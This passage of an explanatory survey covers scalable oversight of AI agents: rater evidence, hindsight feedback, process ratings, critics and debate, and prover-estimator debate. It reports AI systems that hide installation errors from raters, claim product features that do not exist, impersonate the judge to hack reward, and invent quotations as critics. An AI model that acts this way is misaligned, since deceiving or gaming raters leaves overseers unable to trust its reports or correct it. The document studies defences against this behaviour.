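Extra evidence helps if it distinguishes outcomes that differ in value, but evidence that looks useful may not do this. In the NumPy example, a log with no mention of the installation means that the agent either installed the library or skipped it. Testing whether Python can load NumPy shows which happened. The same kind of test doesn't help with CUDA, because the log already confirms a successful installation, and CUDA won't run whether the agent never tried to install it or tried, failed and hid the error. A list of the agent's commands distinguishes the outcomes in both examples, because it shows whether the agent tried to install the software and whether it discarded error messages.

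| What the rater sees | CUDA: did the agent stop or hide a failure? | NumPy: did the agent install it or skip it? |
|---|---|---|
| Log only | Cannot tell | Cannot tell |
| Log and a test of whether the package works | Cannot tell | Can tell |
| Log and a list of commands | Can tell | Can tell |

Once the rater can tell the outcomes apart, every trajectory's apparent return equals its true return. The agent then learns to install NumPy quietly and to leave CUDA alone when the installation will probably fail. No level of trust or suspicion from the rater achieved either result. In these examples the missing evidence is a line or two of text, which takes almost no effort to show.

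### Paying for a few full inspections

Gathering complete evidence is often a lot of work, since someone may have to replay a session of several hundred actions or test a program by hand. As Lang and colleagues propose, developers can do this for some episodes and rely on quick ratings for the rest. In *Balancing Label Quantity and Quality for Scalable Elicitation*, Mallen and Belrose (2024) measured how best to divide a budget between careful and cheap labels.

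Mallen and Belrose used text questions with two possible answers. The cheap labels came from a small language model, Qwen-1.5 0.5B, which still made many mistakes after some training on each task. A careful label cost $1 and a cheap one $0.10, in an invented currency. They trained a larger model, Llama-3 8B, on cheap labels first and careful labels second, and looked for the split between the two that gave the highest accuracy. The table shows their results for this method, averaged over three tasks. The label counts assume that developers spend the whole budget at these prices.

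| Budget | Cheap labels | Careful labels | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| $17 | 170 | 0 | 60% |
| $65 | 650 | 0 | 70% |
| $257 | about 1,220 | about 135 | 77% |
| $1,025 | about 420 | about 980 | 82% |
| $4,097 | 0 | 4,097 | 87% |

With little money, cheap labels are the better buy, because a few dozen careful ones teach this model too little. With a lot of money, careful labels can do the whole job. At $257, a mixture works best. Nine tenths of the labels are cheap at that point, but the careful ones take up roughly half the money. (The published share is rounded, so the true figure could be anywhere from a third to almost two thirds.)

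More capable models needed fewer careful labels. On MMLU, a collection of exam questions, 256 to 1,024 labels brought out most of Llama-3 70B's knowledge but did not reliably do so for the 8B model. GPT-4o-mini reached 92% accuracy with ten examples, the smallest number that OpenAI's training service accepts. A few expensive inspections may therefore improve a model's accuracy a lot if it has already learned the answer.

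The cheap labels in this experiment contained errors, but no policy was learning to exploit them. In the CUDA example, every rater who relies on the log makes the same mistake about hidden failures, and the policy benefits from it. Suppose p = 0.5, p_hide = 0.5 and r = 1, and developers collect scores for 1,000 episodes. Reading a log costs $0.10 and a full inspection costs $1. The developers inspect a random share f of the episodes, and the reward model averages the scores for each kind of trajectory. Inspectors give a hidden failure −5 and log readers give it −2, so hiding errors earns 4.5 − 1.5f on average, while logging them earns 3.5. Honest logging earns more only if f is greater than two thirds. That takes 667 inspections and brings the total cost, including reading the other logs, to about $700, compared with $1,000 for inspecting everything.

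Developers can save more by weighting the inspected cases more heavily. With 100 inspections, at a total cost of $190, each inspection would have to count more than 18 times as much as an ordinary rating.

Extra weight is useless if the inspections miss the hidden failures, which may be rare. Suppose that 10% of logs don't mention CUDA and one in ten of those conceals a failure, so 1% of all episodes contain a hidden failure. Developers who inspect at random need 299 inspections, costing $299, for a 95% chance of finding at least one. If raters first flag the logs they have doubts about, 29 inspections are enough. Raters would have to read about 290 logs to find those 29, which brings the total cost to about $58. However, an agent that forged a success message would raise no doubts, so developers should still inspect some episodes at random.

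Mallen and Belrose tried something similar by buying careful labels for the questions on which the partly trained model was least certain. On a budget of $257, accuracy rose from 77% to 79%, a difference within the margin of error. They also warn that reinforcement learning may bring difficulties that their two-answer tasks lack. The study didn't involve rating agents, so it supports mixing labels in general but doesn't show how many inspections RLHF would need. Developers can also use careful labels to train a lie detector instead of rewarding the policy directly.

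### Waiting for the consequences

Some evidence becomes available only later. For example, a customer finds out whether a television has 8K resolution after buying it. *RLHS* (Liang, Hu and colleagues, 2025) tested whether a chatbot becomes more honest if raters learn the outcome before they give feedback.

The chatbot advised customers on three products, using a table of features that the customers could not see. The customer's true utility was −1 if the purchase failed their stated requirement, 0 if they bought nothing, and up to 1 if the purchase met the requirement, depending on how close its price was to that of the cheapest suitable option. During training, a larger language model, Llama-3.1-70B, played the customer, simulated the outcome and supplied the feedback. In one version, it judged the chatbot straight after the conversation. In another, called partial hindsight, it first learned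 whether the purchase met the requirement.

With immediate feedback, a chatbot based on Llama-2-7B reached an average rating of 0.97 on a scale from −1 to 1, while its true utility fell to −0.71. It had learned to claim features that the products lacked. With partial hindsight, the average rating was only 0.41, but true utility was 0.18. A customer's expectations depend on what the chatbot claims, so immediate feedback rewards false claims that raise those expectations. The simulated outcome for a given product doesn't depend on the claims, so a false claim doesn't raise the rating once the outcome is known. Liang and colleagues argue that hindsight feedback works even if the simulation is somewhat inaccurate. When they used the chatbot's own small model as the simulator, true utility was still 0.12.

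They then recruited 200 people to shop with one of two chatbots based on Llama-3-8B. Each participant received a requirement, asked about the products, decided whether to buy and rated the service. Buyers then learned whether the product met the requirement, and everyone gave a second rating.

| Measure | Trained on immediate feedback | Trained with partial hindsight |
|---|---|---|
| First rating (1 to 5) | 3.74 | 3.69 |
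| Second rating (1 to 5) | 2.65 | 3.71 |
| True utility | −0.16 | 0.43 |
| Regret rate | 64% | 23% |

The first ratings are almost identical, so feedback at the end of the conversation would have given developers no reason to prefer the more honest chatbot. The study measures how the finished chatbots treated people, but a model simulated the feedback used to train them. Liang and colleagues checked this simulated feedback in ten scenarios with 30 participants each, and the model's choice of store matched the majority's every time. Ten scenarios are a small sample, and all came from the same simple shopping setup.

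Liang and colleagues distinguish the problem they address, which they call human misprediction, from the partial observability that Lang and colleagues study. They write that in Lang and colleagues' setting, the user's gain or loss comes from the interaction itself, and the AI withholds information to avoid a low score. In Liang and colleagues' setting, the gain or loss depends on what the user does afterwards. The distinction is useful because someone can read every word of a business plan and still misjudge how the business will do. But customers in the experiment expected the wrong outcome because they could not see the table of features, so the results don't show how much hindsight would help a rater who saw all the facts and still predicted badly.

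How much a simulation helps a rater who lacks facts depends on the information it starts from. The simulated shop could reveal a missing feature because the features were on record. A simulation that started from a CUDA log showing no errors would give the rater only another guess about whether the agent had hidden a failure.

The outcome, real or simulated, may also leave out something that matters. In one of the researchers' failure cases, a customer wanted the cheapest dishwasher with adjustable racks. The chatbot trained with partial hindsight mentioned only a suitable model costing $950, although it had information about another at $770. The customer bought the $950 model and would have learned afterwards that it did have adjustable racks. On the study's scale, this purchase scores 770/950, or 0.81, while honest advice would have led to a score of 1. Partial hindsight covers only the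 product the customer bought, so it can still reward a chatbot for concealing the alternatives. Liang and colleagues also tested a version in which the rater learns about all the products.

Slow consequences are another difficulty. Liang and colleagues prove that when a rater sees N steps of the aftermath, the comparison between two returns is off by at most

γ^(N+1) · (r_max − r_min) / (1 − γ),

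where r_max and r_min are the highest and lowest rewards possible in one step, and γ is the discount factor, which sets how much each later step counts relative to the one before. If the rewards span 1 point and γ is 0.9, waiting 50 steps reduces the possible error to about 0.05. If γ is 0.99, so that the distant future matters more, the possible error after 50 steps is still 60, and after 500 steps it is 0.65. Some consequences never appear at all. A program with a security hole looks fine in hindsight if nobody happens to attack it.

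### Rating the steps as well as the result

The reason to rate an agent's process along with its result is that raters can then catch a skipped security check without waiting for an attack. *Beyond Task Completion* (2026) uses the term "corrupt success" for an agent that reaches the right final state while breaking mandatory rules. *CXBench* (2026), a set of tests for customer-service agents, gives separate verdicts on the outcome and the process for this reason. When a bank customer disputes a charge, the outcome check covers whether the agent filed a dispute with the right details, so an agent can pass it without ever giving the customer the disclosures the bank requires.

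*Willful Disobedience* (2026) examined agents that had received perfect scores on an outcome-based benchmark. In 128 of 140 records, Anthropic's model Claude wrote to the user and called a tool in the same message, which the rules prohibited. The violation is minor and often doesn't affect the customer, so the count shows how much outcome checks miss but not how much harm results. The researchers also tested whether one of their process scores could identify runs that failed on outcome. Given one failed and one successful run, it would rank them correctly about 68% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. An agent can follow the rules and still fail, so process ratings can't replace outcome checks.

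Some developers already train agents on step ratings. In *Scaling Multiagent Systems with Process Rewards* (2026), a language model called the coach scores each action from 0 to 10, and tools return both their output and any error messages. Such a coach could catch the CUDA agent, but only if it read the commands, because the agent had already discarded the errors from the output.

Human ratings of individual steps are harder to obtain. *AgentProcessBench* (2026) contains such ratings for tool-using agents, but researchers use them to test how well language models judge the steps. *Neglected Free Lunch from Post-training* (2026) calls it prohibitively expensive to have humans rate every step of an agent's work, which may take hundreds of actions. One response to the cost is to use AI monitors that read whole trajectories. The same paper says that reward models trained on step ratings often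 fail to transfer to other tasks, and *A Survey on Agentic Multimodal Large Language Models* (2025) warns that step-level rewards are still open to reward hacking, since a policy can learn steps that look diligent.

A complete record can also be too much for people to use. In *Understanding User Experiences of Computer Use Agents* (2025), seven participants had to pause the agent to keep up with the information on the screen, though a participant who had turned off previews of the agent's actions didn't notice that it had put four croissants in the shopping cart. *Plans They Abandon, Reports They Author* (2026) reviews earlier studies, including one in which four software engineers became less engaged as a task went on and another in which seventeen developers described their oversight as spot checks and rules of thumb.

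Presenting an agent's work more clearly helps raters, but it can also make them overconfident. *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (2026) tested a new interface for reviewing what an agent had done. The twelve participants found errors faster with it, by about two thirds of a standard deviation. But when they missed an error, they reported higher confidence that the agent was right, and they often justified wrong verdicts by pointing to the agent's "reasonable" process. Twelve people are too few for precise estimates, but if raters judge this way during training, a policy can earn reward for a process that merely sounds reasonable.

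### When the AI influences what the rater observes

Much of an agent's record consists of its own commentary and summaries, so the agent partly controls what the rater learns about it. Lang and colleagues exclude the most direct form of this influence by assuming that observations depend on the state of the environment and not on anything the AI tells the rater, such as a false assurance that an investment is growing.

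*Observation Interference in Partially Observable Assistance Games* (Emmons, Oesterheld and colleagues, 2024) studies an AI assistant that can choose what a person observes. In the model, the person and the assistant act in the same environment, and each sees only part of it. They share a reward function, but only the person knows exactly what it rewards. The assistant interferes with observations when it takes an action that gives the person a less informative observation than another action with the same effect on the environment and the same immediate reward. One observation is more informative than another if someone could produce the second from the first by deleting or scrambling parts of it, without knowing the true state of the environment.

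The assistant in this model has the same goal as the person, and in simple cases it reveals its failures. In one example, the assistant installs CUDA on a machine with logging turned off, and the installation succeeds half the time. The person decides whether to run an experiment, which is worth 1 if CUDA works and −2 if it doesn't. Without a log, running the experiment would lose 0.5 on average, so the person does nothing and gets 0. If the assistant turns logging on, the person runs the experiment only after a success and gets 0.5 on average. The best assistant therefore turns logging on. The RLHF agent in Lang and colleagues' example learned to hide errors because it benefited from a favourable rating, whereas this assistant benefits from the person's later decision. Emmons and colleagues prove more generally that an assistant with no private information never needs to interfere.

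If the assistant does have private information, interference can be the best policy. Suppose someone is choosing from a list of CUDA versions, and only the assistant knows which are compatible with the rest of their system. If it has no other way to communicate, it should remove the incompatible versions from the list. A message would make this unnecessary, but Emmons and colleagues note that messages take time to read and that people may misunderstand them. Filtering the list also loses no information if the person knows the assistant's policy, because they can then infer that the remaining versions are exactly the compatible ones.

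In another of their examples, the assistant deceives a person who is choosing between two computers with different processors. To learn whether this person generally prefers machines built for graphics chips, it disguises one of the computers as a graphics machine and observes which one the person picks. This can be the best policy when people simply choose what they like best and cannot tell the assistant their preferences. When the person and the assistant can communicate in both directions, the assistant no longer needs the deception.

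The last reason for interference is human error, and it bears directly on how much raters should see. Suppose that a command has two possible flags. The worse one is worth 0, and the better one is worth either 1 or 7, with equal probability. A full manual gives the exact values, while a short summary shows only which flag is better, so that its expected value is 4. The person chooses by the same sigmoid formula that describes raters, with β at 1. The average results are

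summary: 4 · σ(4) ≈ 3.93

manual: ½ · 1 · σ(1) + ½ · 7 · σ(7) ≈ 3.86

People do slightly better with less information here because the formula treats them as careless when little is at stake, and the summary hides which cases those are. This is different from getting tired while reading a long log, and Emmons and colleagues didn't test it on people. In simulations of a shopper choosing among five products, they found that hiding options only did harm when the assistant had no private information, and that the assistant had more to gain from hiding them when it knew more about the products.

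Developers therefore can't treat every omission as misconduct, and a rater who penalises all of them will discourage useful summaries too. But these results are about an assistant that already shares the person's goals. Developers use RLHF to try to produce such an assistant, so they can't assume they already have one. Emmons and colleagues suggest that future systems could disclose when they have withheld something and let users override the decision. An agent trained on ratings might score higher by leaving out the disclosure, just as the CUDA agent did by discarding its errors. The list of commands solved the installation examples, but it would fail in the same way if the agent could edit it, so developers would have to record it somewhere the agent can't reach.

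## AI critics and debate as help for raters

A rater can judge both installation examples from a list of commands partly because the list is so short. The record of a longer session may fill thousands of lines, only one of which matters. A rater may not have time to read them all, but another AI can. If it shows the rater the important line, the rater only has to check that line, which takes far less work than searching for it. Researchers call an AI that does this a critic. In a debate, two AIs argue for opposite verdicts in front of a judge, who has the rater's role, and each AI can point out what the other leaves out.

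### A picture revealed pixel by pixel

Irving, Christiano and Amodei proposed training AIs through debate in *AI safety via debate* (2018). In this zero-sum game, two AIs each answer a question and then take turns making short statements, and a person decides which of them said the most useful true things. The proposal depends on lying being harder in this game than refuting a lie, and Irving and colleagues say that only experiments can show where this holds.

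Their own experiment used images of handwritten digits. The judge was a neural network they had trained to recognise a digit from four or six bright pixels chosen at random. One debater had to argue for the correct digit and the other for a wrong one. Both debaters saw the whole image, and they took turns revealing one bright pixel each. The judge saw only the revealed pixels and then decided which digit they fitted best. The table shows how often the judge got the digit right.

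| Pixels the judge sees | Random pixels, no debate | Debate, liar can switch digits | Debate, liar commits to one digit |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 48.2% | 59.7% | 85.2% |
| 6 | 59.4% | 74.4% | 88.9% |

The judge sees the same number of pixels in every column, so the improvement comes from more informative pixels. If the image shows a 7 and the liar calls it a 1, the honest debater can reveal the far end of the top bar, where a 1 has no ink. Six random pixels might all come from the stem. The scoring also favored the liar, because Irving and colleagues counted an image as a loss for the honest debater if any of the nine possible lies succeeded.

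Much of the gain comes from making the liar commit to a digit in advance. A liar who hasn't committed can reveal pixels that suggest a 9, then switch to a 4 if the honest debater rules out the 9.

Some lies still worked, mostly claims that a digit was an 8 or a 9. A 5 passes easily for an 8 because most of its strokes lie where an 8 also has strokes. To refute the lie, the honest debater would have to show the empty space where the 8 should have ink, but the rules allowed debaters to show only bright pixels. An agent accused of something it never did has the same difficulty, since it must prove an absence.

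In this experiment, a search program rather than trained AIs chose the debaters' moves. It tried 10,000 continuations for each move, with full access to the judge, so the results reflect nearly perfect play against a judge that never changes.

Debate can also test a claim about an entire record without the judge reading all of it. Irving and colleagues explain the method with a count of prime numbers, but it works equally well for a log. Suppose an agent claims that a log of 1,048,576 lines contains seven errors, when it contains eight. The agent must give a count for each half, and the judge checks that the two counts add up to seven. At least one of them must be wrong. The critic points out the wrong half, and the agent divides that half in the same way. After 20 divisions, only one line is left for the judge to read.

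Irving and colleagues prove a general version of this. With perfect debaters, a judge who can only do quick calculations can settle any problem in PSPACE, the class of problems a computer can solve with a moderate amount of memory, however long it takes. A judge who checks one AI's answer without an opponent can settle only problems in NP, whose solutions have short proofs. *Towards a Theory of Learnability via Debate* (2026) objects that the theorem is about which answers a debate can certify, while oversight also needs a training process that teaches a model to find them.

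### Judges who cannot read the story

The debate experiments most similar to rating an AI without reading its log use stories from QuALITY, the collection on which Wen and colleagues tested their raters. The debaters can read the whole story, but the judge sees only a question, two possible answers and what the debaters write or quote. Software marks the quotations that match the story, so debaters can quote selectively but can't pass off invented quotations as real.

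In *Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts* (Michael, Mahdi and colleagues, 2023), people served as both debaters and judges, including 12 members of New York University's debate team. In each turn, a debater could write 750 characters, of which up to 250 could be quotations. The judge decided when to stop, and lost a little of their score for every extra round. The researchers compared debate with consultancy, in which the judge questions a single expert who has to defend the wrong answer half the time. They describe consultancy as a worst case of RLHF, with one AI trying to convince a rater who can't tell true from false.

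In *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers* (2024), Khan, Hughes and colleagues replaced the debaters with GPT-4-Turbo. It wrote 16 versions of each argument, and a second model chose the most persuasive.

| Debaters and judges | Debate | Consultancy | Judge without help |
|---|---|---|---|
| People debating, people judging (Michael and colleagues) | 84% | 74% | not measured |
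| GPT-4 debating, people judging (Michael and colleagues) | 78% | 80% | not measured |
| GPT-4-Turbo debating, people judging (Khan and colleagues) | 88% | 78% | 60% |
| GPT-4-Turbo debating, an AI judging (Khan and colleagues) | 76% | 54% | 48% |

Judges in the human debates saw only 3.5% of the story on average, yet their accuracy came within about nine percentage points of the 92.5% that Michael and colleagues estimate as the upper limit for these questions. In 52% of the mistaken verdicts after human consultancies, the judge had failed to get the key evidence out of a dishonest consultant. In a debate, the opponent can quote that evidence. The most common problem after debates, found in 46% of the mistaken verdicts, was that the honest debater had overlooked a good argument or passage. In Khan and colleagues' debates, too, wrong verdicts most often came from a weak argument by the honest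 side, usually because it had chosen poor quotations.

In 2023, GPT-4 debaters helped judges no more than GPT-4 consultants did. The debaters quoted less than half as much of the story as human debaters did, and 35% of what they quoted was repetition. GPT-4 consultants were also bad at lying, and judges did better when the consultant defended the wrong answer than the right one.

Khan and colleagues also varied how strongly they selected for persuasive arguments. Stronger selection made judges more accurate in debates and less accurate in consultancies. In debates, it helped the debater arguing for the correct answer more than the one arguing for the wrong answer. The debate result is encouraging for training, which selects for persuasion in a similar way.

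However, consultancy is easy to beat because half of the consultants have instructions to mislead. *Confirmation bias* (2025) notes that other researchers have criticised it as a benchmark for this reason. Its structure is still common in practice. *Human-LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* (2026) points out that anyone deciding whether to accept a single model's answer is in much the same position as the judge of a consultant.

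In *On scalable oversight with weak LLMs judging strong LLMs*, Kenton, Siegel and colleagues (2024) extended the comparison to nine tasks, with weaker AI models as judges. Debate beat consultancy on all nine, but it clearly beat an unaided judge only on the three tasks where the debaters had an article that the judge couldn't see. On those three, a judge who could read the article did at least as well without debate. On the other tasks, such as mathematics and logic, judge and debaters had the same information, and debate helped a little or not at all. These results favour debate when the rater lacks access to the evidence or time to read it, but reading the whole record properly works at least as well when the rater can do so.

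The same study let the AI choose which answer to defend, as a model does in ordinary use. A judge facing a single consultant was equally convinced whether the consultant had chosen the right or wrong answer. In debates, the judge was slightly less likely to accept a correct choice but much better at rejecting a wrong one. Training on debate verdicts would therefore be less likely to reinforce a model's existing mistakes.

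All the successes with hidden texts depended on verified quotations. Khan and colleagues say that without verified quotations, a dishonest debater could make up a story in which the wrong answer is right, and the judge would have no way to find out.

### Written critiques and invented faults

A critic can also help a rater without a formal debate. Saunders and colleagues, in *Self-critiquing models for assisting human evaluators* (2022), gave raters a list of possible flaws written by a model. The raters reported more flaws at every level of severity, with the largest increase in minor ones, and rated the answers lower. They took about as long as before and edited only 15.3% of the model's critiques that they used. The critic had learned from the work of the same pool of raters, and the researchers describe the result as raters becoming more careful. A critic of this kind mainly helps raters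 notice flaws they could have recognised themselves.

If an AI critic's comments lead raters to lower their ratings, the new ratings are more accurate only if the flaws are real. McAleese and colleagues studied this in *LLM Critics Help Catch LLM Bugs* (2024) by paying contractors to insert subtle bugs into programs written by ChatGPT. The contractors, who knew what the bugs were, then ranked critiques of those programs. Each of the critic's comments quoted the code it referred to, so the reader knew where to look. Longer critiques were more likely to contain invented bugs and trivial complaints.

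Even a fairly reliable critic can report more invented faults than real ones. Suppose 10 out of 100 programs have a serious bug, and the critic flags 80% of the faulty programs and 20% of the sound ones. It will flag 8 faulty programs and 18 sound ones. A rater who trusted the critic every time would reject more than twice as many sound programs as faulty ones, and training would then teach the policy to avoid whatever the critic tends to flag. For programs like those that misled Wen and colleagues' raters, a critic could instead supply an input that makes the program fail. The rater can run the program on that input and check the result, so an invented bug is unlikely to mislead them.

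### Training against a critic

In most of this research, the AIs debated but did not learn from the verdicts. Training is a harder test because both sides can learn tricks that work on the judge. In *Training Language Models to Win Debates with Self-Play Improves Judge Accuracy* (2024), Arnesen, Rein and Michael trained debaters against each other on QuALITY. According to a FAR.AI talk, *Empirical Progress on Debate*, the AI judge in an earlier study had believed consultants about 90% of the time, which made consultancy look worse than it was. Arnesen and colleagues therefore trained a better-calibrated judge. Judges still became more accurate as the debaters improved, and this effect was significant only for debate.

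The most informative training experiment so far is Google DeepMind's *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF* (Kenton, Janzer and colleagues, 2026). The researchers trained a model of the Gemini 2.5 Flash class on competition mathematics, using RLHF with an AI in place of the human rater (RLAIF). The judge was a weaker model, Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite. The model being trained wrote a solution and then, in a second role, a critique of it. The judge read both and voted eight times on whether the final answer was correct. The solver's reward was the share of votes that the answer was correct, and the critic's was the remaining share. The researchers used the correct answers only to measure the results.

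Without a critic, the solver's reward kept rising while its accuracy fell. It learned to add comments to its solutions that impersonated the judge. Such comments appeared in about 90% of solutions by the time training was 30% complete, and later in almost all of them. The judge's responses shrank from 3,000 words to 500 and became more superficial. With a critic, the judge remained accurate for much longer and the solver did not develop the same tricks. Accuracy on new problems peaked at 74.7%, compared with 72.6% without a critic and 77.3% when the researchers used the correct answers as the reward. With the critic, accuracy then stayed near its peak, which is more useful than the higher peak itself because developers without an answer key can't tell when to stop training.

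The critic also learned to exploit the judge. In early runs without a word limit, it won almost every time by writing at great length. Kenton and colleagues solved this by limiting critiques to 50 to 150 words. They think a critic will learn to fool the judge unless developers restrict it somehow. The critic conceded often at the start of training but rarely by the end, even when instructed to confirm correct solutions. When the researchers weakened the judge by preventing it from reasoning at length, the critic routinely invented quotations from the solution or claimed that the solver had misread the question. Letting the solver reply helped the judge considerably, although the solver's replies also came to include capital letters and accusations. A program that compared quotations with the solution, like the one in the QuALITY experiments, could have caught the invented ones.

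Kenton and colleagues also told the solver to give wrong answers and the critic to mislead the judge. Training largely overrode these instructions, and the solver reached about the same peak accuracy as before. They call this a relatively mild test. Training might not so easily override deception that came from a model's own goals.

Other recent results are more mixed. Kenton and colleagues describe a similar experiment by Wells and colleagues (2026) in which the solver became more accurate but the critic increasingly fooled the judge with false objections. They note that Wells and colleagues used easier problems, most of which the model could solve before training, and they think this led the researchers to weaken the model by limiting how long it could reason. In *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (2026), Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal tested whether debate gives a weak judge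 better reward labels when the debaters are not trained. Debate helped only when the critic was better than the judge at telling right answers from wrong ones. *When does debate help a weak judge?* reports better allocation of rewards on code, logic and mathematics, but the researchers discarded several data sets because the supposedly correct labels were often wrong. One was APPS, which Wen and colleagues had used for their programming task.

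The judge in the DeepMind experiment could read the entire solution and needed help only to understand it. The result is therefore evidence that critics help judges who have limited skill or attention, but it is not much evidence about whether they help when the solver hides information from the judge.

### What it takes to expose a hidden installation error

Suppose the agent in the CUDA example installs the drivers, fails to install CUDA and discards the error messages. A critic can correct the rating only if it has information about the failure, is rewarded for reporting it and can prove it to the rater.

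A critic that receives only the log the rater sees can do no more than remind the rater that a silent log is suspicious. To do more, it needs the list of commands or something equally revealing, and it must notice the relevant command often enough to affect training. At the settings used earlier for full inspections, the critic, like the inspectors, must expose more than two thirds of hidden failures before training stops favoring hiding them.

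The critic has to expose a larger share of hidden failures if the rater starts to rely on it. A rater who assumes that every log without a complaint is harmless gives an undetected failure 1 point instead of −2. An exposed failure still scores −5. If the critic exposes a share c of hidden failures, hiding a failure earns on average (1 − c) · 1 + c · (−5) = 1 − 6c, which is more than the −4 for logging it honestly as long as c is below five sixths. A critic that exposes 75% of hidden failures would therefore be good enough only if the rater stayed suspicious of logs without complaints.

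A critic that notices the failure still needs a reason to report it. The rewards in Kenton and colleagues' 2026 experiment give it one. If six of the judge's eight votes accept the installation, the critic gets 0.25. If the evidence reduces this to one vote, it gets 0.875. The critic's reward and its opponent's always add up to 1, so silence can't benefit both sides. But if developers also gave each side a bonus larger than 0.625 for a discussion that looks honest and cooperative, and exposing the error would forfeit it, both sides would do better by keeping quiet. Irving and colleagues warn against rewards of this kind, because developers have no independent way to recognise honesty and the two AIs can agree on a consistent lie. They also consider an AI that breaks into the software running the debate and makes both sides win.

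Two debaters can both have reason to keep quiet about a failure they share, even when one side's gain is always the other's loss. For example, suppose two agents each installed the software and discarded the error messages, and a judge only compares their work. If one agent exposes the other's failure, the other can make the same accusation in return, so neither gains an advantage. A critic that didn't install the software itself doesn't have this problem. Developers could also reward the disclosure itself, whichever side it hurts more.

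If the evidence no longer exists, rewards and knowledge don't help. Suppose that nobody recorded the commands, the error messages are gone, and both debaters know whether the agent hid a failure. The critic wants a bad rating for the agent in either case, and the agent wants a good one. Both can make the same statements whether or not there was a failure, so if they debate as well as possible, the average rating will be the same in both cases. Irving and colleagues give the example of a coin toss, which nobody can usefully debate if the coin is never revealed. A debater may still find other evidence that the rater could check, such as half-copied files left on the disk by a failed installation. If the agent deleted those too, the rater still has to guess.

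False accusations raise the opposite problem. An agent that sensibly stopped after installing the drivers has to prove that it never tried to install CUDA, which is hard if it can only show what it did do. A complete list of its commands makes this possible, as long as the agent can't edit the list. The critic can search the list, and if it accuses the agent without quoting an installation command, the judge can assume there isn't one. Irving and colleagues describe a similar inference in a game where two debaters argue over whether a photo shows a cat or a dog, and each may reveal one pixel. A debater who doesn't reveal a pixel to refute a claim about it in effect admits that the claim is true.

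Debate could also help with the NumPy installation, in which agents learn to print unwanted reports so that raters will believe them. If the critic questions whether NumPy was installed, an agent that installed it quietly can load the library in front of the judge, but an agent that skipped the installation can't. If this demonstration takes negligible effort, the quiet installation gets its true average return and scores higher than verbose logging or skipping. A critic that questions every installation would remove some of the benefit of giving evidence only on request, since the judge would have to watch a demonstration each time.

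### Flaws that neither debater can find

A false claim may also survive because neither debater can find the flaw, even though both know there is one. In the example of the log with eight errors, the critic could count the errors in each half and see which count was wrong, but some claims can't be checked this way. Beth Barnes described this difficulty in 2020 as the obfuscated arguments problem. Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues (2025) explain it with prime numbers in *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate*.

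Suppose a dishonest debater claims that a certain 600-digit number is prime, when it is the product of two large primes. Both debaters learn from a quick calculation called the Miller-Rabin test that the number is not prime, but the test doesn't give its factors. The dishonest debater divides all the smaller numbers that could be factors into ten ranges and claims that none of the ranges contains one. To identify the false claim, the honest debater would have to locate a factor, which no known method can do in a reasonable time for numbers of this kind. The honest debater can only guess, and has to guess again each time the chosen range is divided into ten. After three divisions, there are 1,000 small claims, and if only one is false, the honest debater will find it by guessing in about one of every 1,000 debates.

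Brown-Cohen and colleagues report that such arguments appeared in Barnes's experiments without anyone designing them. They could also arise in software, where a reviewer may be confident that a large program has a bug but unable to find it. An earlier solution by Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras (2024) requires the debaters to write out the whole argument in a form that people can check. This prevents obfuscation but gives up the main advantage of debate, which is that the judge needs only a small part of the argument.

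Prover-estimator debate changes what the honest side has to do. One AI, the prover, makes the main claim and divides it into smaller ones. The other, the estimator, only has to state how probable each smaller claim is, rather than find the false one. The prover then picks a small claim and bets that the estimator's probability for it is too high or too low. The two repeat the process with that claim until they reach one that a person can judge directly. The prover also earns rewards along the way for correctly predicting inconsistencies between the estimator's successive probabilities.

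A simplified version with one division shows why this helps. The estimator knows that the number is not prime, so it gives the main claim a probability of 0. It has no idea which range contains the factor, so it says that exactly one of the ten claims is false and gives each a 90% chance of being true. These estimates are consistent with each other, because if one claim must be false, all ten can't be true. The prover now has to pick a claim and bet. If it bets that 90% is too low, it wins 0.1 when the claim is true and loses 0.9 when the claim is false. The prover doesn't know where the factor is either, so on average it gets

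0.9 · 0.1 − 0.1 · 0.9 = 0.

The prover gains nothing from the obfuscated argument. If it knew which claim was false, it could win 0.9 by betting against the estimate, but the bet would reveal the flaw.

The estimator can treat an honest argument in the same way. Suppose the number is prime and all ten claims are true. An estimator that wrongly gives the main claim a probability of 0 can still give each of the ten a 90% chance, as if one of them were false. Its error is 1 on the main claim but only 0.1 on each smaller claim, so the honest prover gains very little by exposing the error. Brown-Cohen and colleagues therefore require honest arguments to be stable. An argument is ρ-stable if, when each smaller claim has at most a probability ε of being wrong, the conclusion changes with probability at most ρ · ε. The rewards grow by a factor of ρ in each round, so that a late win can make up for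 earlier losses.

If an argument needs every one of its claims to be right, its ρ is the number of claims, so an argument with 300 claims has a ρ of 300. Arguments from many independent pieces of evidence have a lower ρ. In Brown-Cohen and colleagues' example, two thirds of the studies of a drug show that it works, and the claim is that most of them do. A quarter of the favourable studies would have to be wrong to overturn this majority, so ρ is 4 whether there are 30 studies or 300. A long mathematical proof is typically unstable, and Brown-Cohen and colleagues suggest that software could check such proofs instead.

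The main theorem on prover-estimator debate has two parts. First, if the prover can answer all the smaller claims correctly and the argument is stable, an honest prover earns at least 1/ρ^(d+1) on average against any estimator, where d is the number of rounds. Second, for any dishonest prover, some estimator limits the prover's average reward, whether or not the argument is stable. Unstable arguments therefore cause some true claims to be rejected but don't cause false ones to be accepted. The second guarantee holds on average over many questions, so the judge can still be wrong about a particular one.

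The estimator needs more computing power than the prover, by a factor that includes 2^(3q) when each claim is split into q smaller ones. That term is 64 when q is 2 and more than a billion when q is 10, so practical versions would have to split each claim into only a few smaller ones. Stability was also difficult to define correctly. An early version of the paper had an error in its main theorem, which three additional authors found and corrected in the July 2026 version.

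The theorem does not cover a missing log, because its proof assumes that the person can reliably judge the evidence the prover supplies in the last round. If the prover forges a log line reporting that CUDA installed correctly, and the person can't tell where the line came from, the estimator loses the bet for doubting it.

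## Lie detectors and asking the model what it knows

A critic can only report what it finds in the record, which may be missing or forged. The AI that did the work may have better information. When an agent types the option that discards error messages, its neural network produces the command and may also represent that the rater won't see a failure. Developers could try to read this information from the network with a lie detector, or train the model to report it. Either approach could reveal facts that raters can't observe, if the model represents those facts and developers can tell a true report from one that only sounds right.

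### Reading deception from activations

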